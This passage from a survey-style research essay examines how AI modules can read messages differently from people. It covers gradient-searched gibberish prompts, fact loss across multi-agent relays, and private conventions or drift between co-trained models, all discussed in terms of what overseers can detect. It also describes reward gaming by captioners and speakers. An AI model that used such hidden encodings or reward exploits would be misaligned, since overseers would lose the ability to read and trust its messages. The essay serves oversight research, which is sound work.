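It is zero when both prompts make every response equally likely, and it grows as the replacement makes the original's typical responses less likely.

The team collected 100 responses to each original prompt. A search program then changed a replacement prompt one token at a time, using the model's gradients to find changes that made those responses more probable. For comparison, the team gave GPT-4 the same responses and had it infer the original prompt.

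One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which most people would consider nearly the same request, but its divergence from the original was 16.3. The search program found a jumble of word fragments, some of them Russian, ending in "of stars efect", with a divergence of only 4.4. The jumble was therefore much closer to the original in its effect on the model, even though a person would judge GPT-4's sentence closer in meaning. If the logarithms are natural, a typical response was about 80 times less likely under the jumble than under the original, and about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's sentence. These ratios are large because the differences at each token multiply over a long response.

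Some of the strings look meaningless but contain real words from several languages. The replacement for a prompt about the problems that could arise from using AI contains "problem", "use" and "AI", along with the Spanish "hay" (there are), most of the Russian for "which", the Norwegian "vil" (will) and the Dutch "zou" (would). The replacement for "Name two ways to aerate soil" includes "két", the Hungarian for "two". An English speaker can't read these strings, but all of those words appear in the training data of a model that has learned from text in many languages.

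This may help to explain why the strings also worked on models that the search had not used, since any model might give a good answer to a string that contains "data model for a driver on a car", whatever surrounds it. The team found 100 strings with a small open model, Vicuna 7B, and then tested them on other models. GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna's responses got the top mark for 71 of the strings, Gemini Pro's for 75, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36.

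The recognizable words are only part of the explanation. When the team replaced single tokens near the start of a string with a marker for an unknown word, the output usually changed more than it did after the same replacement in an ordinary prompt, so the apparently meaningless fragments also affected the output.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested comprehension more strictly. Their search started with the words of an ordinary passage, shuffled them, mixed in exclamation marks, and then changed tokens until two small models were likely to translate the result back into the original. They then asked ordinary questions about the garbled passages. One set of passages described things that don't exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory. The other consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. The figures are the percentages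 of correct answers:

| Model | Invented facts: original | Shuffled | Garbled | Arithmetic: original | Shuffled | Garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |

None of these three models took part in the search. The important comparison is with the column for shuffled passages, which contain the original words and the exclamation marks but did not go through the search. GPT-4o did far better on the garbled versions than on the shuffled ones, so the search had added something that helps a model recover how the words fit together. On arithmetic, where the relations between words matter more, even the best of the three models lost a quarter of its accuracy compared with the original text.

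Duan and colleagues also examined how one of the models, Llama 3 8B, processed the strings. Removing a token that came from the original passage generally changed the model's final internal state more than removing an added token, which suggests that the model largely filters out the noise. Its internal representation of the garbled passage also moved closer to that of the original as the model processed the question, especially at the words related to the passage. The model apparently uses the question to help interpret the string. A person might do the same with a badly damaged note, but the comparison covers only models, so it doesn't show how well a patient person could understand these strings.

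### Why these strings are a special case

Both papers show that a text can carry detailed instructions or facts to a model even when a person can't read it. They don't show whether, or how often, ordinary messages do this, because a program that searches the possible strings for a particular effect can find ones that a normal sender would almost never write. Vicuna's vocabulary, for example, has 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{45}$ possible strings of ten tokens.

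Models may also process optimized prompts differently from ordinary ones. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared the two on factual questions, such as which continent an island belongs to. In one of the small models tested, the optimized prompts raised accuracy from 29% to 46%. Their perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, was about 75 times that of ordinary prompts.

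Kervadec and colleagues then recorded which internal units each prompt activated. Two prompts of the same kind shared between 33% and 66% of their active units, while an ordinary prompt and an optimized one shared at most 26%. Even when an ordinary prompt and an optimized one produced the same answer, the model used largely different units to reach it. An explanation of how a model processes an optimized prompt may therefore not apply to an ordinary one such as "The dog eats the apples".

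This seems to conflict with Duan and colleagues, who found that the garbled and original passages became more alike inside the model. The different goals of the two searches may explain the conflict. Duan and colleagues looked for strings that a model could translate back into the original, while Kervadec and colleagues looked for whatever produced the right answer. Kervadec and colleagues also used much smaller models, and the overlap was somewhat greater in the larger of their two models.

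Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings still contain words from the original passages. Removing those words from the search made the results much worse. So even here, most of what the models understood probably came from vocabulary that people share.

An overseer would also immediately notice a string like this in a log. It has no clear meaning to a human reader, so nobody could mistake it for a complete account of what the receiver was told. A fluent message with a similar hidden effect would be more troubling. Melamed and colleagues tried to make their strings more fluent by penalizing improbable text during the search. The new strings contained fewer strange tokens, but in 70% of cases they matched the original prompt's effect less well than strings found without the penalty. They still matched it better than GPT-4's readable guess in 81% of cases.

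## Messages passed through several modules

Researchers found most of the effects described so far by editing prompts by hand. In a system of modules, a model writes the message, so asking the model for a different format can change the message's content as well as its appearance. The receiver may then write its own message, and the effect of the first message's form can fade, persist or grow from one module to the next.

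### Modules that see only the previous message

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a system loses when its modules depend entirely on each other's messages. They divided mathematics problems among several calls to the same model. The first module reads the problem, and each later module reads only the message before it. In the comparison version, every module also receives the original problem. Everything else is the same, so the difference in accuracy is the loss from relying on the messages.

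The experiments covered 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, using 200 problems from each of two benchmarks. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, and GSM-Hard is a harder version of a set of school word problems. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, had the largest loss in the main tests. With four modules, it solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems when every module saw the problem and 15.0% from messages alone, a loss of 40.5 points. It solved 79.5% in a single call. Its successor, Gemma 4 12B, solved 86.5% in a single call but still lost 37.0 points in the same pipeline.

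Missing content seems to cause the loss. On GSM-Hard, the team also gave each module a copy of the problem with at most one word left visible. This did not improve accuracy for any of the three models tested, so a longer prompt did not help by itself. An overseer could see what was missing by comparing the first message with the problem, so this is an omission rather than an interpretation gap.

### Lists and prose

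A second experiment tried to separate content from form. In a pipeline of three modules, the team changed one module's instruction in two ways. The instruction asked either for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" or for those plus "every relationship stated between them". It also asked for either a structured list or a restatement in plain prose. The table gives the resulting losses for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in percentage points:

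| What the instruction asked for | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

With 200 problems, each figure is uncertain by about 5.5 points, so the two figures in the upper row may not differ. The 25-point difference in the lower row is much too large to be chance. Hua and colleagues' objection about rigid scoring doesn't explain it either, because the scoring program could read at least 95.5% of the final answers in every MATH-500 run at the standard length limit.

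On MATH-500, leaving out the request for relationships lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across nine models, and asking for a list lowered them by 5.2. When the team added a tenth model, which had to run with a shorter length limit, the average losses became 6.7 and 7.1. Form therefore mattered about as much as content on this benchmark. On GSM-Hard, where the team tested four models, the choice between list and prose changed the loss by less than five points on three of them.

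### Did the list contain the same information?

These figures would measure an interpretation gap only if the list and the prose had the same meaning. Their meanings may differ because Bu and colleagues gave the sender two different instructions instead of formatting one text in two ways, and a sender may leave things out of a list that it would have mentioned in prose.

In an invented example, the problem is "A pencil costs 40 cents and a pen costs twice as much. How much do three pens cost?" A module that lists the quantities might write "Pencil: 40 cents. Pens: 3. Find: total cost of the pens." The module that receives this list can't solve the problem, because the list omits that a pen costs twice as much as a pencil. It would be hard for a module that restates the problem in prose to write a natural sentence about the pens without mentioning how their price relates to the pencil's.

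The team's averages support this explanation. For Gemma 3 12B, lists lost 2.5 points more than prose when the instruction asked for relationships and 25 points more when it did not. Bu and colleagues call the average of these two differences (13.75) the effect of form, $F$, and half the gap between them (11.25) the interaction, $I$. The extra loss from using a list is therefore $F - I$ when the instruction asks for relationships and $F + I$ when it does not. Averaged over the nine models, $F$ was 5.2 and $I$ was 5.5, so lists lost 0.3 points less than prose when the instruction asked for relationships and 10.7 points more when it did not.

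If receivers simply had trouble reading lists, the list should have done worse in both cases. Asking for relationships saved 11.8 points in a list but only 0.8 in prose, presumably because the prose already included most of them. So most of the apparent effect of form probably came from missing content. However, averages can hide opposite effects in different models, and some receivers may still have found lists harder to use.

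The wording of the instruction also mattered. Rewriting all the prompts in this pipeline without mathematical vocabulary reduced the loss from the shorter list by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had shown a loss. Many competition problems concern shapes or functions, and a sender that took "numerical quantities" literally would have left these out. This may also be why the list did so little harm on GSM-Hard, whose problems are mostly about numbers. But the same kind of rewriting did not reduce the loss in the four-module pipeline, so the explanation is incomplete.

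A direct test would take one message written as a list, rewrite it as prose without adding or removing anything, have people check the rewrite, and send both versions to the same receiver.

### Copying facts through six relays

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested five formats over a longer chain. Each chain began with a short work briefing containing twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what nobody should do. The first model rewrote the briefing in one of the formats. The next model saw only that message and rewrote all of it in the same format, and so on for six relays. After each relay, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

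With a strong model (DeepSeek-v4-flash) in every position, the sixth message supported at least 97.3% of the correct answers in every format. Most of the loss occurred when the first model converted the briefing. Messages made of labels and values lost 2.7 points at that step and then stayed level. Only free prose lost more facts after that, dropping 0.4 points between the first relay and the sixth.

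With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model doing the copying, recall after six relays ranged from 81.7% in the best format to 61.2% in the worst, a spread of 20.5 points. Zeng also counted how many facts still appeared in their original words, a measure that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the message. The table gives these percentages for the small model:

| Format | After the first relay | After the sixth relay |
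|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to preserve every fact | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| JSON with six fixed fields | 84.2 | 80.0 |
| Free prose | 87.3 | 70.7 |
| Lines with a subject, a predicate and an object | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| Lines with a label and a value | 72.5 | 59.3 |

JSON's rigid format made the first step harder for the small model, but JSON then preserved facts much better than the other formats. Zeng suggests that JSON's fixed fields give each fact a stable place. Another explanation is that models have seen a great deal of JSON in training. An experiment with only one fixed set of fields can't separate these two explanations.

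The experiment measures only how well the models copy information, since every model had to pass on the complete briefing and none had to decide anything. A module could copy all twelve facts perfectly from both a list and a paragraph and still approve a refund more often after reading the paragraph, so the strong model's near-perfect recall doesn't show that it has no interpretation gap. An overseer can see most of the small model's losses by comparing a late message with the original briefing. But the overseer could not have predicted from the meaning of the first message that its format would affect how many facts were lost later.

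Zeng's results also don't separate the difficulty of reading a format from the difficulty of writing it, because each model had to read a message in that format and write another one in it.

### Formats in systems that solve a task

*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) compared three formats for messages between agents: free prose, a semi-structured format with labelled slots, and a JSON-style format with fixed fields. The agents worked on programming problems and on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Averaged over both tasks and four ways of organizing the agents, accuracy was 21.1% with free prose, 18.6% with the semi-structured format and 17.9% with the JSON-style format.

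The differences are small, and some can't have come from how a receiver reads a message. In one of the four arrangements, the agents worked separately and the system took a majority vote, so no agent read another's text. Structured output still lowered average accuracy there, from 22% to 17%. In the three arrangements where agents exchanged messages, the drop was smaller, from 20.8% to 18.2%. Having to fill in the fields probably made it harder for the agents to produce a good answer.

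The ranking also depended on the agents' instructions. Bai and Shi used two automatic methods to improve each agent's prompt. After the first, free prose averaged 22.8% and the structured format 22.1%. After the second, free prose averaged 21.3% and the structured format 24.1%. A developer who tested the formats with only the original prompts would have concluded that structure hurts performance, but better instructions could remove or reverse the difference.

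The formats also differed in content. In the sample messages that Bai and Shi print, the structured versions include a confidence level and a next step, which the free prose lacks. Such additions can affect performance. When Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, removed the field for what the sender has done or needs from the receiver, a score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 69.9 to 64.9.

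### Paraphrases and senders' own restatements

*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) came closer to changing only the wording. In it, groups of agents answer questions using evidence that is split among them. All the agents share some evidence, but it suggests a wrong answer or none. A few agents each hold one more piece, and only these pieces together reveal the correct answer. A router program checks which evidence each message restates and forwards the original sentences to the agents that lack them.

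The team then kept the router's selection of evidence and changed the text that it forwarded. The table gives the change in group accuracy compared with forwarding the original sentences, in percentage points, across two small open models, two benchmarks and groups of 16 or 32 agents:

| Text that the router forwarded | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model's neutral paraphrase of the evidence | −2 to 0 |
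| Claims that a model extracted from the sender's message | −58 to −23 |
| The sender's own sentence restating the evidence | −51 to −35 |

The paraphrases are the best evidence in these experiments that ordinary rewording can be nearly harmless. The team checked their length and whether they kept the numbers, but not whether they kept the meaning. This weakness matters less than usual, since accidental changes of meaning would probably have made the accuracy loss larger. The result is limited because a group's majority vote can stay the same while individual agents change their answers, and because the paraphrases did not include unusual layouts or punctuation.

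The senders' restatements did so much more harm because they often changed or added to the content. Between 59% and 73% of them came from agents that were arguing for a wrong answer at the time. In one case, the evidence described a newly discovered chemical leak that made a community center safe only for short visits, but the sender wrote that the center was "now confirmed safe for a full day". An overseer with access to the evidence could spot the contradiction immediately.

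Another of the team's experiments fits the idea of an interpretation gap better. They gave single agents a fixed set of messages that contained all the evidence needed and no one else's answers. The agents already had each shared sentence, but on one benchmark, adding eight copies of each reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 78% to 70% and Olmo-3-7B's from 67% to 44%. On the other, a set of navigation puzzles, Qwen's accuracy fell from 75% to 25% and Olmo's from 54% to 9%. A person might give repeated statements more weight if they took them for independent reports, but someone who knew they were copies would learn nothing from the extra ones.

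A sender can also blur distinctions without stating anything false. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) studied a chain in which one agent neutrally reports a political claim, a second assesses it critically, and a third rates its truth from the assessment alone. A separate model converted the texts into vectors, and Fernandez measured the distance between the average vectors for claims with different correct ratings. The neutral report left this distance almost unchanged, but the critical assessment reduced it by 10.3%. In a run with 50 claims spread evenly over five ratings, the last agent rated 90% of them "half-true" or "barely-true". The vectors only approximate what that agent could distinguish, so the link between the two results is only suggestive. Still, rewriting did less damage when the writer's task was to preserve the text than when it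 was to judge it, which agrees with the difference between neutral paraphrases and senders' own restatements.

### Wrong answers from an earlier module

The content of a message can have a large effect even when the receiver has good reason to disregard it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five receiving models the evidence needed to answer a question and compared their answers with and without another model's draft. Of the 2,667 items the receivers answered correctly without the draft, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading it. In the worst combination of model and benchmark, the share was 32%.

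Rerunning the receiver does not explain these changes. In a control on database queries with the same number of calls in each condition, GPT-4o mini changed 17 correct answers to wrong ones when it saw the draft and two when it did not. In 77 of 82 examined cases where a correct answer became wrong, the receiver had adopted the draft's wrong answer.

An overseer can see this influence in the log, where the draft contains a wrong answer and the receiver repeats it. When the team reversed the draft's conclusion and rewrote the supporting reasoning, the receiver's accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations tested. Part of this effect came from the rewritten reasoning. Changing only the final answer and one sentence that stated the conclusion had a statistically significant effect in four of nine combinations.

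The overseer could still misjudge how much weight the receiver gives to a warning. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, relabelling the draft from a teammate's work to "unverified tool output" made no detectable difference to how often the draft overrode a correct answer, and neither did removing the label. The receivers ignored a difference in meaning that most people would take into account. Labels do matter in some settings, as in Dutta and colleagues' experiment with unverified quotations.

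Deleting the drafts would not be a good general solution. It improved accuracy when the draft was wrong, but lowered it by 21 to 25 points when the draft was right.

### When effects build up and when they disappear

The refund example shows what can happen to a difference in form as a message passes through several modules. The approver grants 90% of requests in wording A, a full sentence, and 20% of those in wording D, which begins with capitals. Suppose a third module, a reviewer, rewrites each request before the approver sees it.

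If the reviewer always produces wording A, the approval rate is 90% whichever version the reviewer received, and the effect of the capitals disappears. If the reviewer copies wording D half the time and changes it to A the other half, 55% of requests that began as D are approved, so the difference shrinks from 70 points to 35. A second reviewer that did the same would reduce the difference to 17.5 points.

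There is a general limit behind this. Let $P_n$ be the probabilities of each possible $n$th message when the chain starts with one version of the text, and $Q_n$ the probabilities when it starts with the other. Define the difference between them as

$$d(P_n, Q_n) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m |P_n(m) - Q_n(m)|$$

which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two versions never lead to the same message. If each module sees only the message before it, then

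$$d(P_{n+1}, Q_{n+1}) \le d(P_n, Q_n)$$

This is another version of the data processing inequality. So a single change of form at the start of such a chain can't make the later messages more and more different in this sense, but it can still become more important. A change from "30 days" to "31 days" may be harmless until it reaches a module that enforces a 30-day deadline.

A difference in form is most likely to last if a module turns it into content. Suppose the reviewer reads the capitals as anger and writes "An angry customer wants a refund for a broken kettle." Later modules will probably keep the word "angry" because it now looks like a fact about the case. Zeng tested how well such facts survive by replacing a person's name with a wrong one after the third relay. Three relays later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format.

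An overseer who read only the reviewer's message could correctly attribute a refusal to the customer's anger. The explanation would be incomplete, because the summarizer's message didn't describe the customer as angry. The overseer would have to compare the two messages to find the step where the claim appeared.

Effects can also build up because each handoff adds a new loss. Of the facts that Zeng's small model preserved through the first relay, 94% survived the next five in JSON and 74% in the worst format. If the rate of loss was constant, each relay preserved about 98.8% of the facts in JSON and 94.2% in the other format, so a difference of less than five points per relay grew to 20 points over five relays. The strong model lost almost no facts.

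Repetition grows with the number of senders rather than with the length of the chain. In the experiments by Siboni and colleagues, the average shared sentence arrived about twice per round in groups of four agents and 41 times in groups of 64, unless the router removed the copies. When the team let the copies through on the puzzles, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 45% in groups of four to 16% in groups of 32.

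Rewriting a message can remove odd punctuation or capitals, but it can't reliably restore a fact that an earlier message left out. To recover that fact, a later module needs the original source. Bu and colleagues tested which modules should see the original problem, using a pipeline where the second message was the one likely to lose information. Showing the problem to the module that read this message improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25.0 points from showing it to every module. Showing it only to the module that wrote the message lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, probably because that module was still instructed to give only the quantities and the question.

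## Modules trained together on a shared task

In most of the systems described so far, the sender and receiver learned language separately, from human writing. A receiver trained this way may react to capitals or word order, but the sender was not trained to use those reactions. In co-training, developers train both modules on a reward for their joint success. Any pattern of wording that helps the receiver succeed then becomes more common, whether or not a person would understand it.

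The usual method is reinforcement learning. The sender tries several messages for the same input, and training makes the messages that earn more than the average reward more likely. If $x$ is the sender's input, $m$ the message, $y$ the receiver's output and $r$ the reward, training increases

$$J = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_{\text{send}}(\cdot|x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{rec}}(\cdot|m)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

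The reward depends on the input and the output, so the message affects it only through the output it leads to. The formula does not measure how a person would interpret the message. If both modules swapped the meanings of "dog" and "cat", $J$ would stay the same, as in Denamganaï's proof for natural language autoencoders, which are also pairs of modules trained together.

The refund example shows how a gap can grow. Suppose the company wants to approve new claimants and refuse repeat claimants, but the summaries don't mention a customer's history. If the summarizer picks its wording at random, the approver is right half the time. If the summarizer uses wording A for new claimants and wording D, with its capitals, for repeat claimants, the approver accepts 90% of the first group and refuses 80% of the second, so it is right 85% of the time. Training on the joint reward therefore pushes the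 summarizer towards using different wordings for the two groups. It also pushes the approver to react more strongly to capitals, because they now predict the right decision.

The summarizer could earn the same reward by writing "repeat claimant", which anyone can read. Because the reward doesn't favour either solution, whether co-training produces a private convention depends on which solution comes up first in training and on any other limits on the message.

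### Three kinds of drift

When modules trained together move away from human language, researchers call it *language drift*. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) divides it into three kinds.

*Structural drift* is a loss of fluency or grammar. One of the team's senders described a picture with "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". An overseer can spot this from the log alone. The team measured it by how improbable the text was under an ordinary language model.

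In *semantic drift*, the text no longer fits what it describes. Another sender, for example, used "tree" to mean the ground. The sentence may still be good English, so an overseer has to compare it with the picture to detect the drift. The automatic measure is how low a probability a model assigns to the sentence when it is also given the picture.

*Pragmatic drift* is a growing difference between what the receiver and a person take from a message. It can occur even when the message is fluent and true, so people can't detect it from the log or the picture. The team measured it roughly by subtracting people's success at the task from the receiver's.

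### Translating through English

An earlier experiment shows the first two kinds clearly. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, had one model translate French captions into English and another translate that English into German. Both had already learned to translate from human examples. The team then trained them together, rewarding the sender when its English made the correct German more probable. The table gives scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation on a scale up to 100:

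| Training | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Receiver only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both models | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for fluent English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Most of the improvement in German came from training the receiver alone. Training the sender too added about two points in German but lowered performance in English by nearly fifteen points.

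One pair of models came to use "punk" for "child". The English message for a child on a rock began "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the German correctly described a child sitting on a rock. The sender used "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the reference translation had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the models apparently developed this private convention during co-training.

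Lee and colleagues tried to keep the messages in English by adding a language model's opinion to the sender's reward:

$$R = \log p_{\text{rec}}(\text{German}\,|\,m) + \beta \log p_{\text{LM}}(m)$$

Adding this term recovered much of the lost English score and improved the German too. But the term depends only on the message, not on the French sentence, so it doesn't measure whether the message is a correct translation. In the team's example, a sender could convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" with the sentence "democracy is a political system", which is good English and would work if the receiver had learned the code.

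The trained models had a milder version of this problem. A sender trained with only the fluency reward left "black" out of a message about an old man in a black jacket. It also scattered quotation marks through its text because they are common in language models' training data. Its English was slightly more probable than that of the sender trained with the picture reward, but further from the correct translation.

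The picture reward came from a separate model that scored how well the message matched the captioned photograph. This reward restored the missing "black", and the team found no cases like "punk" when using both rewards. With a language model trained on image captions, the English score reached 26.2, close to its starting value. All of these scores measure how closely the messages match reference translations, and no one tested whether people could use the messages.

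### True sentences that people misread

A picture reward can check that a message is true, but a receiver could still infer more from a true message than a person would. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this with a game in which the sender sees two clip-art scenes and describes one, and the receiver tries to pick the scene described. When one person chose the most distinctive human-written caption, another picked the right scene 97% of the time, even when the scenes were similar.

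The team first compared several kinds of sender. One learned only from the reward and used a vocabulary of 100 arbitrary symbols. Its receiver was right 98% of the time, while people were right 50% of the time, which is chance. A sender that learned from both the reward and human captions scored 94% with its receiver and 71% with people. A captioning model trained without the reward scored 78% with people, so adding the reward to the training had made the sender less useful to people.

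These messages contained errors of grammar and meaning, which could explain why people did worse. The team therefore built a sender that could only choose among the captions people had already written for the correct scene. Every message was then fluent and true, so structural and semantic drift were impossible. The receiver always learned alongside the sender, but the team varied how many other parts the training could change:

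| Parts that the reward could change | Receiver's success | People's success |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| The choice and the sender's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| The choice and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

As more parts adapted, the receiver went from four points behind people to eight points ahead. In one case the sender chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the receiver picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues did not establish what the sentence had come to mean to the pair, but they suggest it was something more specific, such as that Mike's hat was yellow or that the correct picture was darker.

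Such a convention could start if the receiver happens to lean towards the darker picture when it reads about a hat. The sender then earns more reward for mentioning the hat when the correct picture is darker, and learns to use that caption only in those cases. This makes the receiver's guess right more often, so training strengthens its habit. A choice among five true captions can carry up to 2.3 bits, and one bit is enough to identify one of two pictures.

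The formula $I(Y;M|S)$ can miss this effect, as it can with the firm names in the insider-trading scenario. If only one caption says that Mike has a hat, the formula attributes the receiver's whole response to the meaning. Comparing the receiver with people works better here because it measures what people got from the sentence.

The comparison is still rough, because a receiver can outscore people by noticing a relevant detail they missed, and two readers with equal scores may be right about different pictures. The fall in people's success, from 92% to 88%, could also be chance. If the team collected 400 human judgements for each sender, as in its main comparison, the drop is just under twice the standard error. The receiver's gain of eight points is much too large to be chance. It is therefore more certain that co-training made the messages work better for the receiver but not for people.

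### Fixed and held-out listeners

Researchers in this field usually call the sender a speaker and the receiver a listener. Freezing the listener is one way to prevent the two from adapting to each other. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on distinctive human captions, then froze it and used it to reward four kinds of speaker. People succeeded more often with three of these speakers than with the same speakers trained alongside a learning listener (75% versus 69%, 86% versus 81%, and 87% versus 86%), but less often with the fourth (68% versus 71%).

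Changing what the speaker could learn made a larger difference. A penalty for moving away from the original captioning model raised people's success from 62% to 69%, still below the original model's 78%. Leaving the captioning model unchanged and training only a component that chose among 20 of the model's sentences worked better. The best version of this design reached 86% with people, even when the listener was also learning.

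*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) notes that freezing the listener largely prevents semantic drift, but that a speaker may still exploit statistical oddities in how the listener responds. Wang, White and colleagues (2021) showed how far such exploitation can go in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*. Their speakers had to identify one of three pictures of coloured shapes to a fixed listener. The team then tested each speaker with a held-out listener, which had learned the same game from different examples and was not used to train the speaker.

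With a vocabulary of 15 relevant tokens, speakers succeeded 90% of the time with their own listener on new games and 80% with a listener they had not trained with. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, they succeeded 94% of the time with their own listener but only 36% with an unfamiliar one, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Testing them only on new pictures with their own listener would have missed this failure. Only 1% of the tokens these speakers used were shape or colour words.

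The listener gave confident answers even to text unlike anything in its training, so a speaker could earn rewards with nonsense that happened to push this particular listener towards the right picture. Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with a group and averaged their probabilities. The listeners agreed about ordinary descriptions but not about nonsense, so nonsense was rewarded less. With 30 listeners, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed, and the share of relevant tokens rose to 48%. Randomly switching off parts of one listener, which imitates a group with less compute, did not help.

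Testing with a held-out listener can reveal a convention that only one pair uses, but not a habit that all the listeners share and people don't. Wang and colleagues' listeners had the same design and learned from the same kind of data, and no people took part in the test.

### Captioners rewarded by a text-only model

Developers now use much the same arrangement to train models that describe images. The idea goes back at least to *CapWAP* (2020), which rewarded a captioning model when a question-answering model could find the right answer in its caption. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the image, and its accuracy is the captioning model's reward. The text-only model stays fixed, so the captioning model is trained to write for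 it, but the two are not fully co-trained.

The captions became much more useful to a model. When a text-only model answered questions from the captions alone, its average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.3%, matching the result for a captioning model with 72 billion parameters. On questions about infographics, accuracy rose from 40.2% to 64.8%. The model answering the questions was a further-trained version of the one that had supplied the rewards, so some of the gain could be specific to that model.

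Other results suggest that most of it did not. Xing and colleagues used the captions to train new image models, including one built on InternLM, which is from a different family. That model averaged 59.6% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 57.4% when it learned from a rival set of captions. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also scored the captions with automatic measures that didn't use the original reader. Coverage of what was in the image rose from 59.3 to 73.7, and factual accuracy from 79.3 to 80.5. The captioner seems mainly to have learned to mention more, which should help people too, at least if they have time to read it all.

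The same research shows that a sender can quickly adapt to a reader's biases. When Xing and colleagues rewarded captions using a model that rated their quality, the captions became shorter until the captioner wrote only ":description". The rating model had been trained on short captions and scored them higher. A different rating model scored long answers higher, and the captioner wrote long passages that had little to do with the image. Rewarding captions by how many questions a text-only model answers correctly from them avoids these failures, because an empty caption gives the model little to answer from. The team still had to shuffle the answer options and ask each question several times, since the text-only model's bias toward certain options otherwise distorted the reward.

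Training can still encourage long captions because each extra detail might answer a question. *CCCaption* (2026) lists excessive length and severe hallucination among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning. To limit length, *CapRL++* reduces the reward for captions longer than 2,048 tokens. For videos, it also rewards valid timestamps in chronological order, in case training for correct answers disrupts the layout. These rules address length and format, but like Lee and colleagues' fluency reward, they don't check how anyone interprets the text.

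A good caption for a model may also differ from a good caption for a person because the two readers need different information, even when the modules share no private convention. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), which trains a captioner to supply what a particular reasoning model needs, points out that captions written for human readability may leave out quantities and structural details. A caption full of coordinates may be tiresome to read, but an overseer can check it.

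### When both sides learn

Some newer systems do train both the writer and the reader. In *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both roles. It receives an image and a question and writes a description, some reasoning and an answer. It then answers the question again using its description but not the image. If the second answer is correct, the description earns a reward. Because the writer and the reader share weights, every update changes both. *Seeing with You* (2026) uses a similar design, in which one model acts as both an "Observer" that writes a caption and a "Solver" that answers from it.

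Training modules together provides feedback that could produce a private convention, and the Vision-SR1 paper reports a test that might have detected one. The test measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, an outside model given the descriptions and questions, failed where the trained model had answered correctly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average over seven benchmarks was 8.7% of all questions, both with and without the description reward. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without. (The averages printed in the paper are about a percentage point higher but show the same pattern.) If the reward had taught the model to write in a way that only it could understand, these figures should have been higher with the reward than without.

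The test is only weak evidence that no convention formed. The team designed it to catch answers that came from general knowledge instead of the image, and it can't distinguish those from answers based on information hidden in the wording. The trained model also had the image when it gave the answers the team counted. Training lasted only 200 steps and included a penalty for departing from the original model, so a convention had little opportunity to develop.

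*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning* (2025) trained the two sides in turn, first a captioner for a text-only reasoner, then the reasoner on the captions. The reward fluctuated with no clear upward trend, and the final gains were marginal. The paper suggests that the reasoner could already understand captions well. If so, the captions contained little that needed special training to interpret. However, training in turns also removes the feedback that strengthens a convention when both sides learn at once.

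### Reasoning text and language agents

A reasoning model's written reasoning is a kind of message from the model to itself. When developers reward only the final answer, this text is like a message between co-trained modules. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such a reward does not limit how far the text can drift from human language. Training a model to imitate examples does limit the drift, because the examples are fixed. Huang and colleagues trained the perceiver in *Be My Eyes* by imitation and left the reasoner frozen, so their system lacks the joint reward that drives this drift.

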